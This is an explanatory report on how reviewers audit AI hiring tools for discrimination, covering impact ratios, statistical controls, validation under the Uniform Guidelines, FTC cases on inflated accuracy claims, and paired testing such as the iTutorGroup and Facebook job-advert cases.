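So far everyone has applied and received a decision, but real records can include people who withdrew. Under the EEOC's guide, a person who withdraws, even informally, no longer counts as an applicant. Suppose the employer adds a 40-minute online game to its application, and another 25 women, but no men, start it and give up. The women's rate stays at 21% if these women are left out, but if they are counted as unsuccessful, it falls to 21 of 125, or 17%, and the ratio falls from 0.70 to 0.56. Under the guide, an employer may also have to justify a requirement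 that discourages one group disproportionately, so a reviewer should ask how many people started the application as well as how many finished it.

Auditors cannot compare selection rates for a group that is missing from the records. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona's public employment agency, whose staff use a commercial platform to find candidates for employers. The data covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022, but included virtually nobody aged 55 or over, a group that makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The auditor could not tell whether these people had failed to register, searches had excluded them, or someone had removed them from the dataset.

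The Barcelona results also depend on which stage the reviewer measures. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not significant. But for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, the agency shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.79. The ratio was 0.76 for full-time jobs and 1.03 for part-time ones. These differences do not show that the software was responsible, because staff chose the search terms and picked the shortlists, and the data did not include candidates' experience.

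Under the Guidelines, agencies usually don't challenge the separate steps of a hiring process if the process as a whole has no adverse impact. The EEOC applies this "bottom line" policy when it decides whether to go to court, but not when it investigates a charge. Employers can't rely on it as a defence, because the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory test that eliminated candidates earlier. Experts may still disagree about the figures for one step. DCI Consulting's *Adverse Impact Analyses in Bazile V. City of Houston* describes a case in which the ratio for the overall promotion process fell below four-fifths, but experts disagreed about whether the ratio of exam pass rates did.

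**Cut-offs.** Raising the CV scorer's cut-off from 50 to 80 lowered its impact ratio from 0.94 to 0.50. High cut-offs generally have this effect. Suppose men's and women's scores both follow a bell curve, and the women's average is lower by a modest 0.3 standard deviations. A cut-off that passes 90% of men gives a ratio of 0.93, one that passes 20% gives 0.63, and one that passes 5% gives 0.52. A vendor can truthfully report the 0.93 ratio while its customers use the tool to pick only the top few candidates. Reviewers should ask for the scores so they can calculate the ratio at any cut-off.

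Bommasani and colleagues analysed about four million applications that the vendor pymetrics had scored for 156 employers. Applicants played online games, and a model recommended them or not based on how they played. With all jobs pooled, the model recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from white people, a ratio of 0.90. The ratios for the other large groups were also above 0.8, consistent with an earlier study by the company's researchers.

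When the team measured each job separately, they found adverse impacts that better results at other jobs had hidden in the total. Of the 772 jobs with enough Black applicants to analyse, 136 showed an adverse impact on Black applicants. Some of those could be false alarms, since hundreds of comparisons will produce a few by chance. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. After the correction, 10.6% of the jobs still showed an adverse impact, and those jobs had received about 26% of all applications from Black people.

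The EEOC's guide allows an employer to pool results for a test that it uses in the same way for several jobs. Pooling is poorly suited to pymetrics, which generally trained a model for each client on the game results of that client's employees. It would make more sense for the 42 models that several companies shared.

Pooling data can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist in any of the separate data sets. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply for one job, where half of the men and half of the women pass, and 200 men and 800 women apply for another, where a tenth of each group passes. In the combined data, 420 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women pass, so the women's pass rate is 0.43 times the men's.

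**Combining traits.** The Guidelines do not require employers to compare subgroups such as Black women and white men. A tool can treat subgroups differently even when it shows no difference by race or sex alone. If a tool passes 60% of white women and Black men but 40% of white men and Black women, and the four groups are the same size, comparisons by race or by sex alone give a ratio of 1. The EEOC's guide says that a neutral procedure with no impact by race or sex is unlikely to have one on a subgroup, which is optimistic given this possibility.

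Subgroups quickly become small as auditors divide people by more characteristics. Ferrara argues that a fixed threshold raises false alarms in small groups and misses real gaps in large ones, and proposes reporting the smallest gap that an auditor can detect at each group's size. If 30% of 200 white men and 10% of 20 Black women pass, the ratio of their pass rates is 0.33, but the difference is not statistically significant on a z-test. A finding of "no significant difference" in such a small group is therefore very weak evidence that the pass rates are equal.

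In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates also halved, from about 18% to 9%, which tends to shrink any gap measured in points. But if the ratio between women's and men's rates had stayed the same, the gap would have fallen only to about 3.3 points, so women's relative position probably improved. An auditor who merged the data from all five years would have missed this change.

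### Controlling for qualifications

The employer may reply that the men who applied had more experience. Regression can test this by comparing men and women who are alike on whatever factors the analyst chooses. For a pass-or-fail decision, a common form is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b \times \text{woman} + c \times \text{years of experience}$$

where *p* is the applicant's chance of passing and "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. If *b* is close to zero, women do about as well as men with the same experience. If *b* is −0.5, a woman's odds of passing are about 61% of those of an equally experienced man. The analyst can add other factors, called controls, in the same way.

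The arguments are mostly about which controls to add. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) warn in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* that leaving out a relevant factor can make a fair decision look biased, or a biased one look fair. Adding an irrelevant factor can also skew the result, and can even hide discrimination. In the earlier career-break example, the model passed everyone without a break and failed everyone with one, so a regression that controls for breaks would find no difference between men and women. The employer's statistician could truthfully report that "comparable" applicants did equally well, even though the model disadvantaged women by penalising breaks.

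Controlling for a factor in effect claims that it is a good reason to reject someone. Title VII requires the employer to prove that claim, and an investigator who accepts every control the employer suggests relieves it of that burden. But without any controls, a tool could be blamed for differences in who applied. The Office of Legal Counsel says complainants must rule out such outside causes, which would make disputes over controls matter more. It seems best to report the gap with and without each disputed control, so that everyone can see how much the control changes it.

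Auditors sometimes can't tell from the data whether it is fair to control for a factor. The Barcelona agency shortlisted candidates in most of the higher education categories about 40% less often than high school graduates, and several of those categories were mostly women. Controlling for education would probably reduce the gap between the sexes. Whether that control is fair depends on whether employers had a good reason to avoid highly educated candidates, and this can't be determined from the records. Galdón-Clavell did not use regression, partly for lack of data on qualifications, and instead compared men and women within categories such as sector and salary band.

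Jung and colleagues propose replacing the list of controls with a single one, an estimate of how likely each person was to meet the decision-maker's own measure of success. The analyst compares people with the same estimate, then checks how much factors missing from the data could change the result. The researchers demonstrated this on 2.2 million police stops in New York. The method is harder to use in hiring, because performance ratings cover only the people hired and can be biased.

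### When nobody recorded race or sex

All of these calculations require the reviewer to know each person's group. Sex was missing from 24% of the Barcelona records, and race from about 60% of the pymetrics records. Under the Guidelines, the agencies may infer adverse impact from missing records if an employer has kept no data and employs few members of a group compared with the local labour market. This gives employers a reason to ask applicants which groups they belong to.

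If the records don't include people's sex or race, a reviewer can estimate them. First names are a rough guide to sex. For race, US lending regulators have used a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname with their address. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant is Black are then 40 × 3 to 60 × 1, or two to one, a probability of about 67%.

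Wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller because they mix the groups together. Suppose a tool passes 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.67, and the reviewer guesses the sex of 75% of each group correctly. The people labelled "men" are then 750 men and 250 women, of whom 27.5% pass, while 22.5% of those labelled "women" pass. The ratio appears to be 0.82, so the tool appears to meet the four-fifths rule.

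Wrong guesses about race can also exaggerate the gap between groups if the errors are related to the score. A method that uses addresses will tend to recognise Black applicants best in mostly Black neighbourhoods. If those neighbourhoods are far from the office and the tool marks people down for distance, the reviewer will pick out the Black applicants with the worst scores. A reviewer should test the guesses on applicants whose race or sex is known, and report how often they are wrong for each group. Bommasani and colleagues chose not to guess and used only the race that applicants had reported. An auditor can also calculate the highest and lowest ratios that people of unknown race or sex could produce.

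### From a disparity to a finding

The EEOC's guide describes the four-fifths rule as a basis for "an initial inference" and for requesting more information. A low ratio does not show which part of the process caused the gap, or whether the tool measures something the job requires. The figures can still be useful to an agency that no longer pursues disparate impact claims, because the Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination.

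A tool could have a ratio of 1 and still treat the groups differently, for example by picking women at random and men on merit. To catch this, a reviewer could use the equal opportunity difference, which *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) defines as the gap between the groups' true positive rates. In hiring, the true positive rate is the share of capable applicants whom the tool advances.

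Metrics can conflict even when they are calculated correctly. Suppose 600 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women can do the job, and the tool advances half of the capable people in each group and nobody else. The equal opportunity difference is zero, but 300 men and 200 women advance, so the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.67. Advancing 100 more capable women would equalise the pass rates, but would give capable women a better chance than capable men. A vendor in this position will naturally prefer to publish the equal opportunity figure, which may be defensible provided the vendor has a trustworthy record of who is capable.

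Selective reporting is harder to defend. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tested AI agents on invented candidates and found a ratio below 0.8 in one of 34 comparisons. A critic could publish only that result, or a vendor could publish only the other 33. Either report would be accurate, but readers also need to know that 34 comparisons were made.

An investigator can look for signs of this in a vendor's reports, such as a metric that changes from one year to the next without explanation, a missing group, a cut-off that no customer uses, or a period that ends just before a major update. The investigator can also ask when the vendor chose its metric and request a dated test plan as proof. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), the EEOC's guidance on AI tools raised the question of whether a vendor had relied only on the four-fifths rule or had also used a standard such as statistical significance.

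The most reliable check is to get the counts for each group by job, stage, month and score, and recalculate the figure in every reasonable way. The investigator can then compare the vendor's figure with the alternatives. If the vendor published a ratio of 0.92 and most of the others are between 0.88 and 0.95, the choice of metric hardly matters. If most are below 0.8, the vendor needs to explain its choice.

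## Checking that a tool does what its maker claims

When a hiring tool passes women at half the rate of men, the employer has to show that the tool's scores relate to the job, and usually asks the vendor for evidence. The vendor may claim that the scores predict job performance, and may also advertise a figure such as "95% accurate" or "zero bias". A reviewer needs to check these claims separately, because either can be true when the other is false.

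If a CV scorer advertised as agreeing with past recruiters 95% of the time does so, the figure is accurate, but it doesn't show that those recruiters chose good workers. A vendor may also invent a bias statistic for a test that does predict job performance. Title VII doesn't require a vendor's advertising to be accurate, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can pursue a vendor for a false figure even if no applicant has lost a job because of it.

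Under the EEOC's Uniform Guidelines, agencies won't accept certain material as proof that a test works, including promotional literature, testimonials, the seller's credentials, data on how many employers use the test, and assumptions based on its name. A vendor's website claim that 500 companies trust its "Job Fit Score" would not count as proof, because it relies on promotion, the number of users, and the test's name.

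### Three kinds of validity

Agencies want a validation study, which is what the EEOC demanded from Kronos. Section 5 of the Guidelines accepts three types of evidence.

Criterion-related validity means scores predict, or correlate with, important elements of job performance. The criterion is the measure of performance, such as the share of calls a customer-service worker resolves. The vendor can score applicants and measure their performance a year later, or it can score current employees and compare the scores with their current performance.

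Content validity means that the test is a representative sample of the job. An applicant who answers six recorded complaints is doing a small piece of customer-service work. The Guidelines don't allow employers to use content validity to justify tests of traits such as intelligence, personality or leadership, or of skills that people will learn on the job.

To establish construct validity, the employer must show that the test measures a characteristic, such as patience, and that people with more of it do the job better. Showing the link to the job normally still requires a criterion-related study, and the Guidelines warn that the whole effort is "extensive and arduous".

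A content study might support a single requirement, such as a year's experience in another call centre, if the work there was similar. It offers little support for a model that adds up hundreds of features of a CV, because writing CVs isn't part of a customer-service job. A game sold as a measure of resilience has the same problem. Most machine-learned tools therefore need a criterion-related study.

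Section 14 sets minimum standards for the research, which normally starts with an analysis of what people in the job do and which parts matter most. Section 15 describes the report that a reviewer should be able to read. For a criterion-related study, the report should include:

- when and where the study took place, and how long after the test someone measured performance
- the job analysis and the reasons for choosing that measure of performance
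- any rating forms, with the instructions to supervisors
- how the researchers chose the sample, and how many people of each race and sex it contained
- average scores, their spread and their correlation with performance, for each group large enough to analyse
- the alternatives that the employer investigated, and their impact
- how the employer set the cut-off

The agencies treat a report without these items as incomplete, unless the employer shows that the missing information is irrelevant or unavailable. The employer should also keep each person's test score, performance and demographic group, without names, and provide them if an agency asks. These records are probably the most useful item, because the agency can use them to redo the calculation.

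### What a correlation of 0.20 is worth

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that a high score goes with neither better nor worse performance. Suppose the vendor scores 50 customer-service employees, compares the scores with the share of calls each one resolves, and finds a correlation of 0.20. The square of 0.20 is 0.04, so the scores account for 4% of the variance in performance.

To see whether chance could explain a correlation *r* among *n* people, the reviewer calculates

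$$t = \frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

With 50 employees, *t* is 0.20 × 6.93 / 0.98, or about 1.4. With 200 employees and the same correlation, it is 0.20 × 14.07 / 0.98, or about 2.9. The Guidelines generally treat a test as related to performance if the result is significant at the 5% level, which requires a *t* of about 2, so only the larger study passes. A study of 50 people would miss a true correlation of 0.20 about seven times in ten, so a failure at that size is weak evidence against the tool.

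A score that explains only four per cent of the variation in job performance can still be useful to an employer. If scores and performance both follow bell curves and the employer takes the top fifth of applicants by score, about 61 of every 100 people it picks will perform better than the average applicant, compared with 50 if it picked at random.

Statistical significance doesn't guarantee even this much. With about 1,540 employees, a correlation of 0.05 is significant, yet picking the top-scoring fifth would yield only 53 better-than-average people in 100. The Guidelines set no minimum correlation, but they call for close review when a large study finds a low correlation and the tool has a large adverse impact. The employer has a poor case if the CV scorer halves women's chances and adds only three better-than-average hires in 100.

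The 1978 Guidelines also warn against choosing weights that fit one sample as closely as possible, which is broadly how machine learning works. Suppose a vendor fits a formula with 30 features to 50 employees, and every feature is pure noise. On average, the formula will account for about 61% of the variance in those 50 people's performance but none of the variance in anyone else's. The reviewer should therefore ask for the correlation among people whose records the vendor did not use to build the model.

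### Studying only the people who got the job

Employers can measure performance only for people they hired, which usually makes a useful tool look worse than it is. Suppose the correlation between scores and job performance is 0.20 among all applicants, and the employer hires the top-scoring 20%. Scores vary less among those hired, so the correlation among them falls to about 0.10. A study of 200 of these employees would probably find no statistically significant correlation.

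Hiring on factors other than the score can distort the result further. If recruiters hire a low scorer only after an outstanding interview, the low scorers on the staff will be unusually good, and the tool may appear to predict nothing or even to give better workers lower scores.

Statisticians can estimate what the correlation would have been among all applicants. In the example, this correction doubles the vendor's figure, from 0.10 back to 0.20, but it depends on an assumption about how widely scores were spread across the whole pool. In 2022 the psychologist Paul Sackett and three colleagues concluded that researchers had often corrected too much, and they lowered the accepted estimates for many hiring methods by 0.10 to 0.20. The Guidelines sensibly require a report to explain any such correction and also give the uncorrected figure.

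An employer could avoid the problem by hiring some people regardless of score, but the Guidelines don't require anyone to do that for a study. A cheaper option would be to score the old CVs of people who joined before the employer bought the tool, provided the vendor had not trained the model on those CVs.

### When the measure of performance is biased

Many studies measure performance by supervisors' ratings, which are cheap to collect but easily biased. A supervisor who knows an employee scored 95 on the hiring test may rate that employee more generously, and the test will then seem to have predicted the rating. The Guidelines tell employers to keep test scores from influencing these ratings.

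Prejudice in supervisors' ratings is harder to remove. If supervisors mark women down, a tool that does the same will correlate more closely with their ratings than a fair one. A reviewer who looks only at the correlation would prefer the biased tool.

The Guidelines call for a separate fairness check when there are enough people to run one. Under them, a test may be unfair if one group typically scores lower and the difference isn't reflected in job performance. If women score ten points below men but resolve as many calls, the employer should change the test or how it uses the scores. But if the study measures performance by the biased ratings, the women will appear to perform worse too, and the tool will pass.

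The reviewer can compare the ratings with measures that supervisors don't control, such as error rates or absences. The reviewer can also look at each supervisor's ratings, which section 15 requires the employer to keep, because the gap may come from two or three supervisors. Small employers are mostly exempt from fairness studies because they have too few staff. The duty generally falls on large employers and test developers. This seems right for AI tools, since a vendor can combine data from many customers.

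### Borrowed and outdated studies

Few employers that buy a CV scorer will run their own study. Suppose an insurer buys one and the vendor offers a study from an airline's call centre. Under section 7 of the Guidelines, the insurer can rely on that study if it is sound and if job analyses at both companies show that staff do substantially the same main tasks. A shared job title isn't enough, because the airline's staff may mostly rebook flights while the insurer's staff talk to people who have just had car accidents.

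The study should also include evidence of fairness for each sizeable group in the insurer's labour market. If it doesn't, and the insurer has too few staff to investigate, the insurer can use the study until research elsewhere shows that the test is unfair. The insurer can't use the study if other differences between the companies are likely to affect the result. The insurer remains responsible in every case, so the Guidelines advise buyers to confirm in advance that the vendor will release its evidence.

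With machine-learned tools, the reviewer has to ask whether two companies are using the same model. The vendor pymetrics generally trained a separate model for each client, so a good result at one client was weak evidence about another.

A study can also go out of date. The Guidelines set no fixed period for how long a study stays current, but they tell employers to consider changes in the job and the labour market. They don't discuss changes in the test itself, presumably because a printed test stayed the same until someone issued a new edition. A vendor can change a model at any time, and the study may then no longer describe the product in use.

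The vendor may reply that the update was minor. A reviewer can test this by running the same CVs through both versions, but the results have to be extremely close to settle the matter. If the old scores correlated at 0.20 with performance and at 0.90 with the new scores, the new scores' correlation with performance could mathematically be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.61. If the two versions correlate at 0.99, the range narrows to between 0.06 and 0.34. The extremes are unlikely in practice, but a correlation of 0.90 between versions does not replace a new study.

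If a vendor updates its model every month but follows new employees for a year to validate it, the results will be about twelve versions behind. The Guidelines let an employer keep using a test while completing a study if it already has substantial evidence that the test works. If the study doesn't show that the test works, the employer can't use this provision as a defence. A vendor that wants usable evidence would do better to update less often.

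### Looking for an alternative with less impact

Even a valid tool may be unlawful if another would serve the employer equally well and harm fewer people. The Guidelines make the search for alternatives, including other ways of using the same tool, part of the validity study. When two procedures are "substantially equally valid", the employer should use the one with less adverse impact.

The CV scorer's cut-off is the easiest thing to vary. Section 5 says a cut-off should normally reflect what counts as acceptable work. If people who score 60 do the job acceptably, the employer needs a reason for demanding 80. The employer may have a reason if it ranks applicants and those below 80 have almost no chance of a job anyway, but it should still consider the effect on each group.

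A lower cut-off gives recruiters more applications to read, so the reviewer should also look for a better model. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the current version passes 200 men and 100 women. The vendor retrains the model without the fields for hobbies and career breaks, and the new version passes 165 men and 135 women. The total is still 300, but the impact ratio rises from 0.50 to 0.82. The model's correlation with performance falls from 0.20 to 0.19.

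In a study of 200 employees, each of those correlations has a margin of error of about 0.13, so nobody can tell which version is better. Under the Guidelines, that makes them substantially equal, and the employer should switch. The Office of Legal Counsel would reach the opposite result, because on its reading the employer wins if the alternative's effectiveness is reasonably debatable, and with samples of this size it nearly always will be. Much of the 2026 opinion's practical effect could come from this rule that the employer wins when the evidence is unclear.

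A vendor can also mislead itself by training twenty versions of a model and picking the one that looks best on a single dataset, because part of that version's advantage will be luck. It should measure both the correlation and the impact ratio again on fresh data before claiming to have found a better model.

### The dispute over validation

The Office of Legal Counsel considers most of these demands unlawful because they force an employer to prove a correlation strong enough to justify the test's impact. It cites law professor Gail Heriot, who calls the requirements "incomprehensible" to a typical employer, and mentions a popular 192-page guide to them. It also predicts that employers will avoid new hiring methods for fear of lawsuits over whether a study is good enough. Its example is *Lopez v. City of Lawrence* (2016), a case about police promotion exams that the employer won after a trial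 and an appeal.

The complaint about cost is fair for a company with 50 employees, which couldn't reliably detect a correlation of 0.20 even if it followed the rules carefully. The Guidelines allow an employer that can't feasibly run a study to reduce the test's impact or justify the test in another lawful way. The complaint is much weaker for a vendor that can spread the cost of one study over hundreds of customers.

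The presumption that tests are job-related also suits traditional exams better than machine-learned scores. Anyone can read a police exam and judge whether its questions relate to policing. Reading several hundred weights on features of a CV doesn't allow the same judgment, so a study of how high scorers perform on the job is almost the only evidence available.

Professionals who design hiring tests have defended the Guidelines. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) published a statement, *The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2025), six months before the opinion, when an executive order had already put the Guidelines in doubt. The society argues that validation is how an employer finds out who merits a job, and that without it "merit" means whatever each manager believes it means. It wants agencies to keep the Guidelines or replace them with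 a modern version.

SIOP also states that well-designed, validated procedures can raise productivity by 20–50%, and fears that rescission would cost the economy billions. Its source is the 2022 review by Sackett and colleagues, whose main conclusion was that psychologists had overestimated how well many procedures work. Rescission wouldn't stop any employer from validating its tests. Many of SIOP's members earn their living from this validation work. SIOP doesn't answer the constitutional argument about racial quotas in its statement.

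SIOP is more convincing on legal risk, warning that without the Guidelines, employers would be less certain how to defend a challenge. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that employers can still be liable for disparate impact despite the opinion. An employer that stopped validating its tools could therefore have no evidence to offer against a private plaintiff. In July 2026, a group of former EEOC leaders, including Burrows, made a similar criticism, calling the opinion "legally flawed" and saying that it "risks misleading employers", according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

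OPM, the federal personnel office, has removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The law firm Seyfarth reports that the EEOC plans to withdraw the validation standards and the related record-keeping rules separately, and has given little explanation except that the Guidelines are older than the 1991 law. For a time, employers might have to keep records under a framework that the EEOC no longer endorses.

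### Checking an advertised figure

An advertised figure is easier to check than a claim about job performance because the vendor has committed to something measurable. US consumer protection law requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so the FTC can start by asking for the test behind the number. The FTC's cases against IntelliVision and Workado involved other kinds of software, but a reviewer could use the same approach on a hiring tool.

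IntelliVision sold facial recognition software for products such as home security systems. It advertised that the software had "zero gender or racial bias", was among the most accurate on the market, and had learned from millions of faces. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for its claims about accuracy and bias. The FTC also alleged that the company had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and had generated variants of those images.

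The difference between the number of images and the number of people matters for bias. Twenty altered pictures of one woman can help software recognise her in poor light, but they don't help it recognise other women. Similarly, a vendor that rewords 5,000 CVs in twenty ways could advertise 100,000 training examples, but any group missing from the original 5,000 would still be missing.

IntelliVision also never defined bias when it claimed "zero bias." Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chair, wrote that a company that leaves the term undefined must be able to support every reasonable interpretation of it. This rule is demanding for vendors of hiring tools, because a tool can pass men and women at equal rates and still reject capable women more often than capable men.

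IntelliVision settled, and the FTC made its order final in January 2025. The order bars the company from misrepresenting the software's accuracy or its performance for different groups, and requires competent testing before the company makes such claims. The company must record how it ran each test, how many images and different people the test included, and whether it altered the images. It must also keep any information that contradicts the results.

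Workado advertised that its tool could detect chatbot-written text with 98% accuracy. According to the FTC's complaint of April 2025, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose writing. Workado had said that the tool's developers used a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been built to classify only academic writing. Such a model might do well on research abstracts but badly on the marketing copy a customer wants to check.

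The FTC made the Workado order final in August 2025. The company may not advertise the accuracy of its detection tools without reliable evidence, must keep that evidence, and had to email customers about the settlement. The FTC brought the Workado complaint under President Trump, so the change of administration did not end this type of case. But in December 2025 the agency set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose software could write fake product reviews, after a White House plan called for a review of orders that burden AI innovation. The Rytr case concerned what customers might do with a tool, not a false performance figure, so it is a poor guide to how the FTC will treat the other two cases.

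Suppose the vendor advertises the CV scorer as "98% accurate and free of bias". The reviewer first obtains the test report and finds out which version the vendor tested, when, and what it counted as a correct answer.

The reviewer then looks at the test sample. Overall accuracy can be meaningless when one answer is much more common than the other. If recruiters rejected 98 of every 100 applicants in the test, a program that rejects everybody is 98% accurate. The reviewer should ask for separate error rates for people who should have passed and people who should have failed. The test conditions also need to match those in which the tool will be used. Results from neatly formatted CVs in one profession may not hold for scanned documents from several countries.

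Finally, the reviewer reruns the test, first on the vendor's own data to see whether it gives the same figure, then on recent applications to the employer. Even a small sample can expose a false accuracy claim. If a tool really is 98% accurate, it will get ten or more cases wrong in fewer than one in 10,000 samples of 100.

Checking a claim about bias takes far more data. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 1% of capable men and 2% of capable women. A reviewer would need to test about 2,300 capable people of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a vendor tested 200 of each and found no significant difference, the tool could still be biased, and no test of any size could show that the bias is exactly zero.

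## Testing the system directly

A reviewer can test a hiring tool without its owner's records by sending it invented applications. The usual method, a paired test, compares two applications that differ only in a protected trait, such as sex, or in a detail that suggests it, such as a first name. Because both have the same qualifications, the reviewer doesn't have to argue with the employer about who was the better candidate.

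### How a paired test works

Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether the CV scorer marks women down. The reviewer collects 400 realistic CVs for customer-service jobs and makes two copies of each, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, picking each name at random from a list of 20 for that sex. The reviewer also randomises which copy goes in first and leaves some time between the two, in case the tool recognises duplicates.

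| | Woman's copy passes | Woman's copy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Man's copy passes | 70 pairs | 32 pairs |
| Man's copy fails | 8 pairs | 290 pairs |

The men's copies pass 102 times (25.5%) and the women's 78 times (19.5%). Both copies get the same result in 360 pairs, so the evidence of bias comes from the other 40. In 32 of those, only the man's copy passes. If sex had no effect on the results, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 5,500 tests. If the reviewer had used 800 unrelated CVs, the same pass rates would barely have been statistically significant, because chance would also have affected which group had the better CVs.

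Some tools also give different results for the same input. A scorer built on a language model might give a CV 78 in the morning and 82 in the afternoon. The reviewer should therefore submit some CVs twice, unchanged, to see how often the results differ.

Researchers have long tested human recruiters in the same way. The *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) of the Défenseur des droits, France's equality body, describes a study in Rouen and other areas that found a relative penalty of 30–40% for applicants of North African origin. For every 100 favourable responses other applicants receive, the same number of applicants of North African origin would receive only 60 to 70. An employer that replaces a biased tool with human recruiters could therefore end up with more biased decisions.

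### One changed birth date

The iTutorGroup case began with a paired test of just two applications. According to HR Dive, the EEOC alleged that the company immediately rejected an applicant who gave her real birth date, then offered her an interview when she reapplied about a day later with a more recent birth date and otherwise identical information.

One pair of applications usually proves little, because a recruiter might judge the same application differently the next day. In this case, though, the software allegedly followed a fixed rule, rejecting all women aged 55 or over and all men aged 60 or over. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, so repeating the test would have added little. Seyfarth points out that the EEOC's complaint described only this rule, although many news reports called the lawsuit an AI case. The EEOC said the software had used the rule to reject more than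 200 people, a number that two applications could not have revealed. iTutorGroup denied the allegations.

Even such a crude rule is easy to miss. A tester who compared applicants aged 35 and 50 would have found nothing. Changing only the applicant's sex would have revealed a difference at 57, when the woman would have failed and the man would have passed, but not at 50 or 65. Testers therefore need to try several values of a trait and test traits in combination.

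The court's September 2023 decree bars the company from asking for a birth date before making a job offer, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The company had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States, so the ban matters only if it resumes. Removing the birth date would change a machine-learned model much less, because the model could use the year someone left school as a proxy.

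### Facebook's job adverts

Testers can also vary the job they advertise and check who sees the advert. The campaign group Global Witness bought adverts on Facebook to test the algorithm that decides which users see them. In Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, describes the method. Global Witness took real vacancies from the job site Indeed, advertised them with gender-neutral wording and pictures, and checked about a week later who had seen the adverts.

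In a 2021 test in Britain, Global Witness let Facebook's delivery system choose who saw its job adverts. Men were 96% of the people who saw the advert for mechanics and 75% of those who saw the one for pilots. Women were 95% of those who saw the advert for nursery nurses and 77% of those who saw the one for psychologists.

Global Witness ran more tests in 2022 and 2023. Dotto (2025), in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, reports that adverts in the Netherlands and five other countries often followed gender stereotypes. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* gives combined figures of 90.9% men in the audience for stereotypically male jobs and 78.6% women in the audience for stereotypically female jobs.

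Two adverts give stronger evidence than one. If more men than women were using Facebook that week, that could explain why one advert went mostly to men, but not why the other went mostly to women. A better explanation is that the algorithm learns from clicks, and men may click more often on adverts for mechanics. But that is a poor excuse to a woman who wants to be a mechanic and misses the advert because of what other women clicked on.

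Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann took their results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which ruled against Facebook's owner, Meta, in February 2025. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented them, the Institute accepted that the research established a presumption of indirect sex discrimination, which Meta then had to refute but did not. It also held that Meta has a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract it, and that Meta had not shown it had done so.

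Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. According to Bannor, it admitted at the hearing that the algorithm uses gender, along with age, interests and location. The company has said publicly that it does not let advertisers target job adverts by gender. That doesn't answer the complaint, because Global Witness had not targeted anyone and the audiences still split by gender. Bannor says that the complainants' research also found differences by age, but the Institute did not find age discrimination.

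They had also complained in France, where the Défenseur des droits reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that Facebook's system treats users differently because of their gender and that this is indirect discrimination. Anadolu Ajansı reports that the institution gave Meta three months to fix the problem. Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The Défenseur's decisions are not binding. If a company ignores a recommendation, the institution can formally instruct it to act by a deadline, and then publish a report naming the company.

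The two rulings depend on how European discrimination law divides the burden of proof. The complainant has to present facts that suggest discrimination, and the company then has to show that there was none. The Défenseur des droits notes that these facts can come from studies and statistics. Global Witness could therefore succeed without seeing any of Meta's code. Under this rule, secrecy also hurts the company's defense, because the company can hardly refute a presumption of discrimination with monitoring results that it never collected or won't disclose. Workday, by contrast, has so far kept its bias tests secret without losing its case.

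The complainants could not tell from the adverts how the algorithm produced the gap. It might have used the gender on people's profiles, their past clicks, or both, and an outside test would give the same result in each case. A company has to know the cause to fix the problem, so a regulator that orders a remedy may need more access than the complainants had.

### What more access adds

| Access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Main cost |
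|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box access: the reviewer sends applications and sees who passes | Different treatment by any trait the reviewer thinks of testing | Triggers that nobody thought of, and the effect on real applicants | Writing realistic CVs and sending enough of them |
| Scores and logs | Small deductions, and what happened to real applicants at each stage | The reason for a score, and anything the company did not log | Extracting the data and protecting applicants' privacy |
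| White-box access: the reviewer inspects code and learned weights | Use of a trait or proxy that nobody thought of testing | The employer's cut-off, and what recruiters do with the scores | Specialists' time, and an agreement on secrecy |

A paired test is much more efficient when the reviewer can see scores. Suppose the CV scorer deducts six points for women's lacrosse, the cut-off is 80, and 8% of the test CVs score between 80 and 86 before the deduction. If the reviewer sees only passes and failures, 8% of pairs will show a difference, and a test of 30 pairs has about a one in twelve chance of showing none. With the scores, the reviewer will see a six-point gap in every pair.

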